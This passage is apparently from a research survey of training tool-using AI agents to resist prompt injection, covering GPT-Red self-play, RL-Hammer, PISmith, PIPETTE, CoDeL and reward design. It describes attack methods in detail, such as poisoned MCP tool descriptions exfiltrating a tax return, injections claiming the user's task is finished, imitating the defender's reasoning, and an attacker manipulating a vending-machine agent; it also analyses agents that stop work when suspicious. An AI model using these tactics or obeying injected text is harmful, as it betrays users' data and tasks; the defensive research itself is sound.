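The unseen attacker was Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that was not used in training. Hashmi and colleagues report that task completion under its attacks rose by 7.72 percentage points, a relative gain of 33.6%. That is a real improvement for a small agent, but the trained agent still failed about seven tasks in ten, even though the attacker was allowed only one injection per attempt.

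Some or even most of this gain could have come from the earlier practice on clean tasks rather than from practice against injections. Hashmi and colleagues did not run Kimi-K3 against the agent that had completed only the first stage. After one round of the second stage, completion was already 29.67%, and two more rounds added about one point.

The results against the attackers used in training show the same pattern. Completion rose by 9.41 points, 6.27 of them in the first stage, before the agent had trained on any injections. A more competent agent completes more tasks whether or not it is under attack. However, when Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage, completion under attack still reached 57.04%, almost the same as with both stages, while completion without attacks reached only 76.67%. Injection training can therefore produce the gain under attack by itself, at least in this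 simulator, and the first stage mainly improves completion without attacks. Even this comparison is approximate, because the two versions used different amounts of computing power.

All these figures measure utility under attack. Hashmi and colleagues did not measure attack success rate, so the table can't show how often the agent followed an injection. An agent that became confused and ran out of actions counts the same as one that followed the attacker's instruction.

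The skills the agent learned on predicted pages in the first stage carried over to real ones. Hashmi and colleagues turned the same first pages into working web pages and ran the agent in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Completion rose from 25.56% to 44.44%, and the share of fields with the correct value rose from 52.50% to 73.24%. But they included no injections in these runs and did not test the agent from the second stage in the browser, so every result under attack comes from the simulator.

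The simulator was much too lenient. The untrained agent completed three quarters of the tasks in the simulator but only one quarter in the browser, partly because the world model accepted badly formed actions that the browser rejected. The judge also accepted wrong answers, such as totals of 10,102 and 8,862 in a task where the correct answer was 21,042. On tasks that required choosing the best option under several conditions, it accepted between 40.0% and 58.3% of simulated attempts, depending on the version of the agent, but no version passed any of these tasks in the browser.

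The world model also altered the attacks, tending to soften or drop requests that would look implausible on a real page. In the evaluation, the exact marker text that the attacker requested appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the trained attackers' attempts, compared with 72.3% to 80.9% of Kimi-K3's. This gap may help explain why Kimi-K3 did so much more damage, and it suggests that the trained attackers' injections were often altered before they reached the agent.

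The method's main attraction is its low cost. One recorded round of the first stage took 20 hours and 46 minutes on two graphics processors. Running the attacker and the judge for the whole test against Kimi-K3 cost less than $40. Hashmi and colleagues don't give a total for training, but a university group could afford work on this scale, though not on the scale of GPT-Red. Predicted pages seem a good way to get a large variety of practice tasks cheaply. A developer would still need to attack the agent in an environment where its actions run to find out whether it has become safer.

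### What the insertion point leaves untested

Even a working environment tests an agent only against injections in places where the attacker can write. GPT-Red can typically write in one tool response, at a point OpenAI has chosen. A real attacker could send two emails one day apart, each harmless on its own, or wait until the agent has the right file open. Resistance to single injections may help against such attacks, but these tasks don't measure whether it does.

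The ban on editing AGENTS.md is reasonable if the user wrote the file. But a software project downloaded from a stranger may include the stranger's AGENTS.md, and the agent may treat that file as the user's own instructions. OpenAI's held-out coding tasks don't cover this case either. They test whether resistance carries over to a new kind of work, but they still confine the attacker to unprivileged files and tool responses.

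Tool descriptions are a larger omission. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A service's provider usually writes its tool descriptions, so these can also be third-party text. In the email example, even if every email in the mailbox were free of injections, a malicious provider could supply a `send_email` tool whose description tells the agent to attach the tax return to every message.

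An agent that has learned to distrust orders in tool responses may not recognise this attack. It reads the description before it calls any tool, and it has to follow descriptions to use tools. Some resistance might carry over, since the agent could still notice that the user never asked it to send a tax return. But GPT-Red's attacker could not edit the tools, so its results don't show that GPT-5.6 resists poisoned descriptions.

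Tests on other models give reason for concern. *MCPTox* (2025) tested 20 agents using 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers. Attacks on OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that attacks through tool descriptions succeeded more than 82% of the time against most of the models it covers, and that simple filters could make matters worse. Both papers appeared before GPT-5.6, so they can't show whether that model has the same weakness.

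Both are also benchmarks, and a public training set with injections in tool descriptions is much harder to find. ToolHazard (Mou and colleagues, 2026) may come closest. Hashmi and colleagues describe it as a system that generates hostile tool environments, attacks and tasks, but it is unclear from this description whether the attacks include poisoned tool descriptions. Developers may also have private training sets with such injections.

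OpenAI's method could probably accommodate such attacks if the injections were inserted into tool descriptions. They would be harder to check than an edited email because a tool description is supposed to instruct the agent, and a legitimate one may require an unusual step, such as reading a configuration file before sending a message. The environment would need to include legitimate descriptions of this kind as well as malicious ones, or the agent could learn to ignore instructions it must follow for its tools to work.

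## Producing the attacks: fixed sets, trained attackers and self-play

Every seeded environment needs an injection, and an agent may go through many thousands of rollouts in training. A developer can take injections from a list, collect them from people, or have a language model write them. The model writes better injections if it can test drafts on the agent, and better ones still if it is trained for the task, but each improvement takes more compute. The injections also have to vary, because an agent trained on one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

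### From templates to trained attackers

Fixed templates take almost no effort to produce. A program puts the attacker's request into a stock phrase and pastes the result into an email or a web page. The agent learns to resist those phrases, or sometimes only to ignore instructions in a certain position, as the Llama model did when it learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple injections of this kind. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* reports that hand-written injections succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version in at most 3% of scenarios, while an attacker model trained against the same version succeeded in 98%.

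Human attacks cost more because the developer has to pay testers or run a contest. But people think of attacks that no template contains, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate. An agent trained on human attacks learns to resist tricks that real people use. However, the collection stops growing when the contest ends, and the agent can overfit to it.

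A prompted attacker model can write a new injection for every task with a few model calls. The quality of the injections depends on the model. In the same tests as above, a prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 25% of scenarios against an undefended copy of itself and in none against GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 did much better in OpenAI's tests, where it roughly matched human attackers on scenarios from a public competition in 2025, with one attempt, no chance to test it, and GPT-5.1 as the defender. The agent sees injections that suit their surroundings, but they all follow one model's patterns, which don't change as the agent improves.

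An attacker produces stronger attacks when it can query the defender. Wallace and colleagues had an untrained attacker attempt direct injections either independently or in sequence so that it could learn from each response, with the same number of queries in both cases. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

But the attacker has to search again for every new task. He and colleagues calculated that running two search methods on 420 tasks, with about 250 attempts per task for each method, could take 209,160 rollouts of the agent. That was too many for them to run even as a test, let alone to produce thousands of training examples. An agent trained on such attacks would learn about its own weaknesses, but only those that an untrained attacker can find.

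Training the attacker by reinforcement learning requires most of the computation up front. The trained attacker can then write an injection for a new task without a long search, because its weights retain what worked during training. RL-Hammer, the method in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on 310 examples, using a single server. The trained attackers succeeded in 98% of test scenarios against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

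In that kind of training the defender's weights don't change, so the attacker specialises in the weaknesses of one version of one model. An RL-Hammer attacker trained against GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of scenarios against that model and in none against GPT-5. An agent trained on such attacks practises on injections that work on it, but it may overfit to the few weaknesses the attacker happened to find. Once training has fixed those weaknesses, the agent learns nothing new from the attacker unless the developer retrains the attacker.

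Self-play trains the attacker and the agent together, so the developer doesn't have to start again. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which applies the idea to harmful content rather than injections, calls this co-training. Self-play takes the most compute of the options because the developer has to run and update at least two models. The agent faces attacks that change as it improves, but it can still overfit if the attacker keeps using variations on one strategy.

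### When nearly every attack fails

A trained attacker needs some successes to learn from, and a robust defender provides very few. RL-Hammer uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as does PISmith, a method that Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, developed to improve on it. The attacker writes a group of injections for the same task. Injection i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the defender obeys it and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

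Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The algorithm makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one injection in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Most groups end that way against a well-defended model. Plain GRPO produced an attacker that succeeded about 60% of the time against a small Llama model, but success against commercial or specially defended models stayed near zero even after long training. Starting with an easy model and then switching to a hard one didn't help, because the attacker overfitted to the easy one. RL-Hammer therefore trains the attacker against both at once. An injection earns partial reward if it works on one model and full reward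 if it works on both, so tricks learned on the easy model sometimes carry over to the hard one.

Yin and colleagues found that rare successes create a problem of their own. GRPO makes the few successful injections more likely, so the next group resembles them more closely and contains fewer new ideas. The attacker can settle on one narrow pattern before it finds anything that works widely. To prevent this, PISmith rewards entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The bonus applies when entropy drops below a set level, and its weight depends on how well the attacks are going:

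β(r̄) = β_base + (β_max − β_base) · (τ − r̄) / τ, if r̄ is below τ

and β_base otherwise, where τ is a chosen level of average reward. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful injections when successes are rare, by a factor of up to 5 in the example that Yin and colleagues give. The attacker thus explores widely while it is failing and concentrates on what works once it succeeds.

PISmith reduces the pressure on the attacker to explore once it has found a reliable attack. This is sensible for testing whether a defence can be broken, since one reliable attack is enough to show that it can. But a developer who collects the attacks as training data wants the attacker to keep exploring.

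### GPT-Red's self-play loop

OpenAI designed GPT-Red to supply training data as well as to test models. The attacker started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and the defenders came from a set of OpenAI models that went up to GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI also mixed in some of its ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions. Each round of self-play takes one of OpenAI's converted tasks and goes as follows:

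1. OpenAI samples a task, with its insertion point and attack goal, and picks one defender from the set.
2. The attacker tests drafts on that defender through a tool, which also returns feedback from judge models. It can write a program that tries many variants.
3. The attacker submits a final version. If it breaks the rules about what a real attacker could control, the attacker's reward is 0.
4. The defender resumes the task with a valid injection in place, and graders check the results for both sides.
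5. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates both models, each on its own rollouts and rewards.

The rewards for tool-borne injections are usually asymmetric, meaning that one side's loss isn't automatically the other's gain. The attacker needs to reach its goal, while the defender has to resist and also finish the user's work. Wallace and colleagues don't publish exact values, but with rewards of 0 and 1 the email task would work like this:

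| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary, keeps the file private | 0 | 1 |
| Writes the summary, forwards the file | 1 | 0 |
| Forwards the file, writes no summary | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps the file private, writes no summary | 0 | 0 |

Neither side is rewarded when the defender gives up, so the attacker gains nothing from text that merely confuses the agent. In AdvSim2Real, by contrast, the attacker was rewarded whenever a task failed. With direct injections, the rewards are often symmetric, so one side wins when the other loses.

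Giving invalid attacks zero reward matters more as the attacker improves, because if they earned reward, the defender would train on situations that never arise.

In a smaller experiment with direct injections, OpenAI tracked the attacker's success rate during self-play. The rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the system message and later produced more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. This progression emerged from the competition, without anyone designing a curriculum.

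### Which comparisons OpenAI made

The best evidence for training the attacker comes from an experiment in which OpenAI trained defenders, starting from a smaller model in the GPT-5 series, against three kinds of attacker: a frozen prompted attacker, a frozen attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust at the end. Wallace and colleagues show this in a graph but give no numbers in the text.

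This experiment used direct injections for both training and testing. The defender had to follow rules from the system or the developer, such as never using a certain word, while the attacker wrote a message with lower priority. An agent reading email has a harder problem, because it needs much of the information in the message that carries the attack. Training against a stronger attacker would probably help there too, but OpenAI has published no equivalent comparison for injections that arrive through tools.

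OpenAI also tested attackers from different stages of self-play against defenders from different stages, again with direct injections. Later attackers were better against nearly every version of the defender, including early ones, so they had evidently kept their old skills while learning to beat the current opponent. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, against a frozen defender, it did well against that defender but worse against unfamiliar ones, and it was more likely to repeat itself. Wallace and colleagues describe the frozen-defender results without showing the data.

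For injections that arrive through tools, OpenAI compared the attackers with each other but did not compare the defenders that training against them would produce. On the competition scenarios, GPT-5.5 beat the human attackers when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5. GPT-Red made more queries, but it was also ahead at equal numbers of queries. In another test, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten unfamiliar scenarios. They progressed similarly on the easy ones, but GPT-Red continued to progress after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

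GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Training clearly produced a better attacker of tool-using agents. The idea that agents also learn better defences by training against such an attacker is an inference, and a study of smaller models gives a reason to treat it with caution.

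### More successful attacks, weaker agents

PIPETTE uses RL-Hammer and PISmith as sources of training data. It ran both attackers on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo, and kept every injection that worked. It built separate collections for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used them to compare training by imitation with training by reinforcement learning.

PISmith was much more successful than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282, despite making twice as many attempts. Against Llama-3.1-8B the two were close, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

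Agents trained on PISmith's attacks were not harder to hijack, which suggests that an attack's success is a poor guide to its value for training. He et al. tested all the agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed attack that imitates the markup separating the parts of a conversation. The other two searched for a working injection, with about 250 attempts per task. For each agent, the table gives the number of tasks on which it was hijacked by the attack that worked best against it.

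| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups. He et al. attribute this to mode collapse, the tendency of an attacker to reuse one successful strategy instead of finding others. If so, PISmith broke more tasks by applying the same few tricks more widely, and the agent learned little from the larger collection of attacks that it wouldn't have learned from the smaller one.

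### New wording for an old trick

Researchers already knew that trained attackers repeat themselves, and both methods try to encourage variety. PISmith uses its entropy bonus. RL-Hammer tested four additional rewards for injections that differed from one another, some based on shared words and others on similarity of meaning. Measured diversity rose, but the attackers often earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the beginning while keeping the attack itself the same.

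These measures fail because they compare whole texts, and much of a text has nothing to do with how the attack works. In one injection, an attacker might claim that the email summary is already finished and ask for a tax return. In another, the attacker might claim that a hotel booking is already finished and ask for a bank transfer. The two injections look very different because they share few words and concern different subjects, but both rely on convincing the agent that its old task is over. An agent that recognized this trick in one would probably recognize it in the other.

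An entropy bonus has a similar weakness. An attacker that can phrase each sentence of one trick in twenty ways has high entropy, so it can earn the bonus without trying another trick. Reinforcement learning will tend to favour rephrasing, because rephrasing is easy and a new strategy may fail.

### How PIPETTE rewards new strategies

He and colleagues developed an attacker, PIPETTE-Red, that earns a bonus for strategies it hasn't used before. Whenever an injection succeeds, a small language model writes a short explanation of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. If the injection combines several tricks, the model explains each one separately.

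A second program turns the explanations into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It then looks for a dictionary of 32 basic strategies from which it can rebuild all the explanations, using only a few strategies for each. In mathematical terms, it minimises

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

where the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the basic strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises using many strategies at once, and α sets the balance between them.

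To judge a new injection, the program finds the five strategies in the dictionary that best match its explanation. A larger language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully these account for the way the injection works. He and colleagues rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1 and call it the explainability score, ES. The coverage reward is

r = s · (1 − ES)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Multiplying by s stops the attacker from earning the bonus with nonsense that no known strategy could explain.

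Suppose the dictionary already contains the trick of presenting a request as an office procedure. An injection that invents a different procedure gets a score near 1 and almost no bonus, even if its wording is new. If the attacker instead falsely states that the summary has been delivered and a new task has begun, and the dictionary contains nothing similar, the score is near 0 and the attacker earns nearly the whole bonus. A successful repeat still earns the ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight of the bonus, so the attacker still benefits from using an old trick when no new one works.

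The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps so that the attacker can't find one new strategy and collect the bonus for it indefinitely. If the dictionary covered only recent attacks, the attacker could rotate among old strategies as the dictionary dropped them, so He and colleagues keep earlier explanations and add a new one only when the existing dictionary explains it poorly.

PIPETTE-Red broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-3.1-8B, the highest figures for both models. Its attacks also made the best training data. Of the 40 test tasks, attackers hijacked the Qwen agent on 8 after reinforcement learning and on 1 after imitation. The figures for Llama were 4 and 2. (These agents had the same training as the ones in the table, without the extra methods that He and colleagues developed for the defender.)

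He and colleagues also used the score to check their explanation of why the other attackers did worse. They built dictionaries from everything each attacker had found up to a given point, and measured how well these explained the unfamiliar fixed attack. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. On Llama, the figures were 0.35 and 0.77.

PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two dictionaries and sometimes fell. A growing collection can't lose strategies, so the fall must come from how the score works. He and colleagues suggest that the many repeated attacks may have crowded rarer ones out of the dictionary. They haven't compared the ratings with human judgements, and PIPETTE-Red had trained on a reward based on the same rating model. The better agents are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the better scores are.

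### How much 40 tasks can show

Searching for attacks takes a lot of compute, so He and colleagues chose 40 tasks where they expected the search to be informative. Fixed attacks had already succeeded on all 40 against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The set is therefore a reasonable stress test, but the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would be hijacked on AgentDojo as a whole, let alone in ordinary use.

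The tasks also repeat attack goals. All ten from the Slack group have the same attack goal, as do seven of the ten from the travel group. If an agent happens to be good or bad at resisting one of these requests, that affects its results on several tasks.

The case against PISmith's data rests mainly on one comparison, in which one agent had 19 failures and the other had 11. The other comparisons differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. Even a difference of eight would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust and their results independent. The agent with 19 failures was also better at ordinary work, so it may have given attackers more opportunities. The results show that a more successful attacker doesn't necessarily provide better training data, but they don't establish that PISmith's data is generally worse.

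The ranking of the two attackers is also uncertain. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that both methods did better against nearly every defence with their full published training than with a smaller shared budget, and that PISmith improved substantially. Giving them different amounts of training than He and colleagues did might change the gap in success, and perhaps the amounts of repetition.

PIPETTE-Red's advantage is more convincing. It had the best result in all four setups, beating the better of its rivals by three to six tasks. After reinforcement learning on its attacks, the Qwen agent was hijacked on 8 test tasks, compared with 19 for the agent trained on PISmith's attacks. Greater caution about tasks in general can't explain that difference, because the agent trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks still completed 59.8% of clean tasks, almost as many as the other agent.

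It is less certain that the coverage reward is responsible. PIPETTE-Red practised on 12 tasks per training step and the other two attackers on four, so over 250 steps it made 3,000 visits to the 560 tasks, compared with 1,000 for each of the others. Seeing more tasks could lead an attacker to more strategies even without the coverage reward. He and colleagues acknowledge differences in sampling and in the size of the collections, but they don't report a run of their attacker without the reward.

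### Many defenders as a source of variety

OpenAI tries to prevent mode collapse by giving the attacker many opponents. Wallace and colleagues write that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies in preliminary experiments with a single defender, but they publish no measurements from those experiments. They add that with many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, the attacker had more to gain from looking for each one's weaknesses.

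Wallace and colleagues show results from an early version of GPT-Red that trained against nine frozen defenders. Attacks that had worked on one defender often failed when OpenAI tried them on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to tailor its approach to each defender. They don't say whether the attacks were direct or tool-borne injections.

However, poor transfer is weak evidence that attacks use different strategies. An RL-Hammer attacker trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 83% of scenarios against that model but in only 2% against GPT-4o, which doesn't show that it had a wide repertoire. Attacks on nine defenders could differ only superficially, like the rephrased injections that He and colleagues describe. A measure of strategies, such as the explainability score, would help to determine whether they do, but OpenAI's comparison counts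 only successes.

Some independent evidence suggests that attackers learn different strategies against different defenders. *Heads of Security* (2026) includes examples from RL-Hammer attackers trained against two defences. The attacker trained against SecAlign wrote long injections that kept repeating the request, while the one trained against the other defence wrote shorter injections claiming that the necessary permissions were already in place. However, the comparison covers only two attack goals, and the shorter injections failed.

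Adding defenders can even reduce the variety of attacks if the attacker can't tell the defenders apart. RL-Hammer's attacker sees only the goal and gets the highest reward when one injection works on every model it faces, which favours universal attacks. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* reports that its attackers often converged on a standard opening and closing that fit any request, so one could use the template without the attacker model. An attacker trained against GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together succeeded in 29% of scenarios against GPT-5-mini, compared with 92% for an attacker trained without GPT-5.

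GPT-Red can query a defender before choosing an attack, so it can use different strategies against different models. This makes OpenAI's claim plausible for GPT-Red in particular. A university group that also used many defenders but didn't let its attacker query them might get the opposite result.

PIPETTE doesn't contradict the claim, because He and colleagues ran their attackers against a frozen model and without queries during an attempt. OpenAI also saw more repetition when it froze the defender. In PIPETTE, the attacker with the coverage reward had both the most success and the most variety, so the two aren't always at odds. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also reports that the more successful trained attackers were the more varied ones. But reinforcement learning didn't automatically make attacks more diverse, and a prompted model's successful attacks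 were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

A coverage reward takes less compute than using many defenders, and a developer could combine the two. A developer could also accept some collapse and pool the attacks from several runs. OpenAI's tests for direct injections include collections from attackers that each specialised in one style, such as imitating the defender's reasoning or exploiting odd formatting. Training on a mixture of such collections would give an agent some variety even if each attacker had only one effective strategy, but it would still miss any strategy that none of them had found.

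## Rewarding the agent for finishing the user's task

An agent that reads an injection can ignore it and finish the user's task, obey it, or stop work. Developers want to discourage obeying. Stopping is harder to score because it keeps the user's files private but leaves the task undone. How developers score stopping affects what kind of agent the training produces.

### Three ways to score eight rollouts

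He et al. train agents with GRPO, the algorithm that RL-Hammer and PISmith use to train attackers. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt's advantage is again its reward minus the average reward for the group of attempts, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the agent attempts the email task eight times with the planted message in the mailbox. In three rollouts it writes the summary and leaves the tax return alone, in two it stops, and in three it forwards the tax return. The developer could choose among three rewards. A safety reward gives 1 whenever the agent doesn't obey the message. A completion reward gives 1 only if the agent also finishes the task. A graded reward gives +1 for finishing, 0 for stopping and −1 for obeying.

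Under the safety reward, five rollouts earn 1 and three earn 0, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The advantage is (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77 for the five and −1.29 for the three. The other columns follow in the same way:

| What the agent does | Rollouts | Safety reward | Completion reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes without obeying | 3 | +0.77 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
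| Stops | 2 | +0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Obeys the injection | 3 | −1.29 | −0.77 | −1.15 |

The safety reward is the same whether the agent stops or finishes the user's task. Stopping is easier, since the agent only has to write a sentence saying that it won't continue. The completion reward discourages stopping, but it gives the agent no more for leaving a summary unfinished than for leaking a tax return. The graded reward gives the agent less for stopping than for finishing the task, but more than for leaking data.

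However, the zero for stopping depends on the other rollouts. Early in training, the agent might obey in six rollouts, stop in two and finish in none. Under the graded reward, stopping then gets +1.73 and obeying −0.58, so the agent learns to stop. Under the completion reward, all eight rollouts earn 0 and the agent learns nothing. The graded reward therefore lets the agent learn from tasks it can't yet finish, but risks teaching it to give up on them. Later in training, with six finished rollouts and two stopped ones, stopping gets −1.73 and the agent learns to avoid it.

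### Attacks have to keep up with the agent

Like an attacker, an agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If each of eight independent attempts earns the reward with probability p, all eight earn the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% when the agent succeeds half the time, but 66% when it succeeds 95% of the time and 92% when it succeeds 99% of the time. As the agent learns to resist a set of attacks, the developer therefore spends more and more compute on rollouts that don't improve it. Under a completion reward, the agent also learns nothing from attacks that always succeed.

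Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, show how quickly an agent can learn to resist fixed attacks. In each round of their method, CoDeL, an attacker model searches for injections that still work on the current agent, and Yang and colleagues then train the agent on what it found. When they used AgentDojo's fixed attacks instead, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and reached zero over the next six. Against the searching attacker, it fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. But on test tasks, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the agent trained with the searching attacker and 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on fixed attacks.

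The search also favours attacks that the agent obeys only several steps after reading them. In training, Yang and colleagues give an attack with the longest possible delay two and a half times as much weight as one that takes effect at once. Without this extra weight, the success rate on test tasks was 7.6%.

### Refusing the injection or finishing the task

Anthropic says it rewards the agent for identifying an injection and refusing to comply, which is closest to the safety reward. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set the goal of ignoring the injection and finishing the task, which is closest to the completion reward.

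Rewarding identification could even favour stopping over finishing. Suppose that in the eight rollouts above, the agent mentions the injection only in the two where it stops, and the developer rewards only refusals that mention it. Those two rollouts get +1.73, while the three good summaries get −0.58 because they don't mention the planted paragraph they ignored. A separate reward for finished work, which Anthropic may well use, would correct the problem. Developers also have a good reason to want the agent to mention an attack, since the user would presumably like to know that someone is trying to get the tax return. An agent that finishes the summary without mentioning the attempt still fully meets OpenAI's stated goal.

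Both companies also train their models on ordinary tasks, where an agent that gives up gets no reward. This discourages stopping in general, but may not discourage it when something looks suspicious. To learn not to stop in those cases, the agent needs tasks that look suspicious but that it can still finish.

### Why the completion reward isn't enough

He et al. reward agents for completing the user's task, but their agents still became somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, even after training on PIPETTE-Red's more varied attacks. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on clean AgentDojo tasks fell from 40.21% to 35.05%.

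They suspect that the problem is giving one score to the whole rollout. In the email task, the agent might open all six messages, note the new meeting time, and then forward the tax return. Every action in that rollout gets the same negative advantage, including the correct ones. An agent that opened the messages and then stopped gets the same score for a different mistake. With enough rollouts the algorithm can work out which actions caused the failures, but in the meantime it may discourage useful tool calls. (AdvSim2Real's success-flip reward may help here, since it pays the attacker for making the agent halt and so gives the agent practice at continuing.)

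### CoDeL's separate grades

CoDeL grades single steps. Yang and colleagues replay a rollout to the point where the agent has just read the injection, and the agent then writes eight alternatives for its next step. One language model grades each alternative for safety and another grades it for progress on the user's task.

| Grade | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Resists the injection: +2.00 | Unclear: −0.50 | Obeys it: −8.00 |
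| Progress | Advances the task: +1.20 | Makes no difference: −0.15 | Wastes the step: −2.50 |

Badly formatted actions also incur a penalty of up to 0.50. Refusing instead of continuing the task counts as a wasted step, as does obeying the injection. A well-formatted step therefore totals +3.20 if the agent continues the task, −0.50 if it stops and −10.50 if it obeys the injection.

Yang and colleagues chose the penalty of −8.00 by asking how suspicious an agent should be before it declines to act. If p is the probability that the content is an attack, acting is worth 3.20(1 − p) − 10.50p on average, while declining is worth −0.50 either way. The two are equal when

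p = (3.20 + 0.50) / (3.20 + 10.50) ≈ 27%

so the agent should decline if it thinks an attack is more likely than that. A penalty of −5.00 would raise the threshold to 34.6%, which they consider too permissive. A penalty of −12.00 would lower it to 20.9%, and they expect that the agent would then refuse too much.

CoDeL's training differs slightly from this calculation because it uses a variant of GRPO called GDPO, which computes a separate advantage for each grade and then adds them. In a group where three steps advance the task, two stop and three obey the injection, the safety grades give +0.77 to the five steps that don't obey and −1.29 to the three that do. The progress grades give +1.29 to the three that advance the task and −0.77 to the rest. The totals are +2.07 for advancing the task, 0 for stopping and −2.07 for obeying. GDPO then rescales these totals across the batch.

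These are the graded reward's advantages multiplied by a constant. Changing −8.00 to −12.00 would not change them, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the distance between two values. If CoDeL added the raw grades before computing advantages, as plain GRPO would, the advantages would be +1.00, +0.39 and −1.25. The large penalty for obeying would make stopping look good by comparison. At least in this group, computing the advantages separately discourages stopping more than the choice of values does.

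The experiments fit this account. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AgentDojo tasks, in per cent:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| CoDeL | 4.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| CoDeL with plain GRPO | 11.0 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| CoDeL without the progress grade | 11.9 | 57.4 | 49.2 |
| CoDeL without the safety grade | 23.7 | 64.7 | 40.7 |

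Without the progress grade, the agent left far more tasks unfinished and obeyed more injections. The progress judge marks obeying an injection as a wasted step, so removing its grade also removes part of the penalty for obeying.

The size of these improvements is less certain than their direction. A small language model simulated the tools and judged the results, whereas AgentDojo normally runs real code and checks the outcome with programs. The test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. The agent also finished more tasks when attacked than when not attacked, which suggests that the clean and attacked tasks differed in difficulty.

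### PIPETTE's feedback on single tokens

He and colleagues tried to make the feedback even more specific. They first taught the agent to make two checks in its reasoning before each action. The agent looks in the latest tool response for any instruction or attempt to redirect it, then checks that every planned tool call serves the user's task. It can use facts from a tool response to pursue the user's goal, but it can't take a new goal from one. The agent learns the format from demonstrations that the original model wrote when prompted to make the checks. During reinforcement learning, a language-model judge rewards the agent for making them, in addition to the reward for completing the task.

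They also give a reward to each token. The developer knows where the injection is, so during training it can show the model the same text with an extra note telling it to ignore the injection, and again with a note telling it to obey. The agent writes its actions without seeing either note. Afterwards, the same model calculates how probable each token would have been with each note, and the token's reward is

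r = log [π(y | context, "ignore" note) / π(y | context, "obey" note)]

where y is the token and π is the model in training. Suppose the agent starts to open the tax return. If the key token has a probability of 0.02 with the "ignore" note and 0.60 with the "obey" note, its reward is log(0.02/0.60) = −3.40. A token in the sentence about the new meeting time might have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, for a reward of +0.92. The algorithm subtracts the batch average, limits extreme values and adds a weighted version of the result to the rollout's advantage. The agent can then get credit for reporting the meeting time even in a rollout where it later forwards the file.

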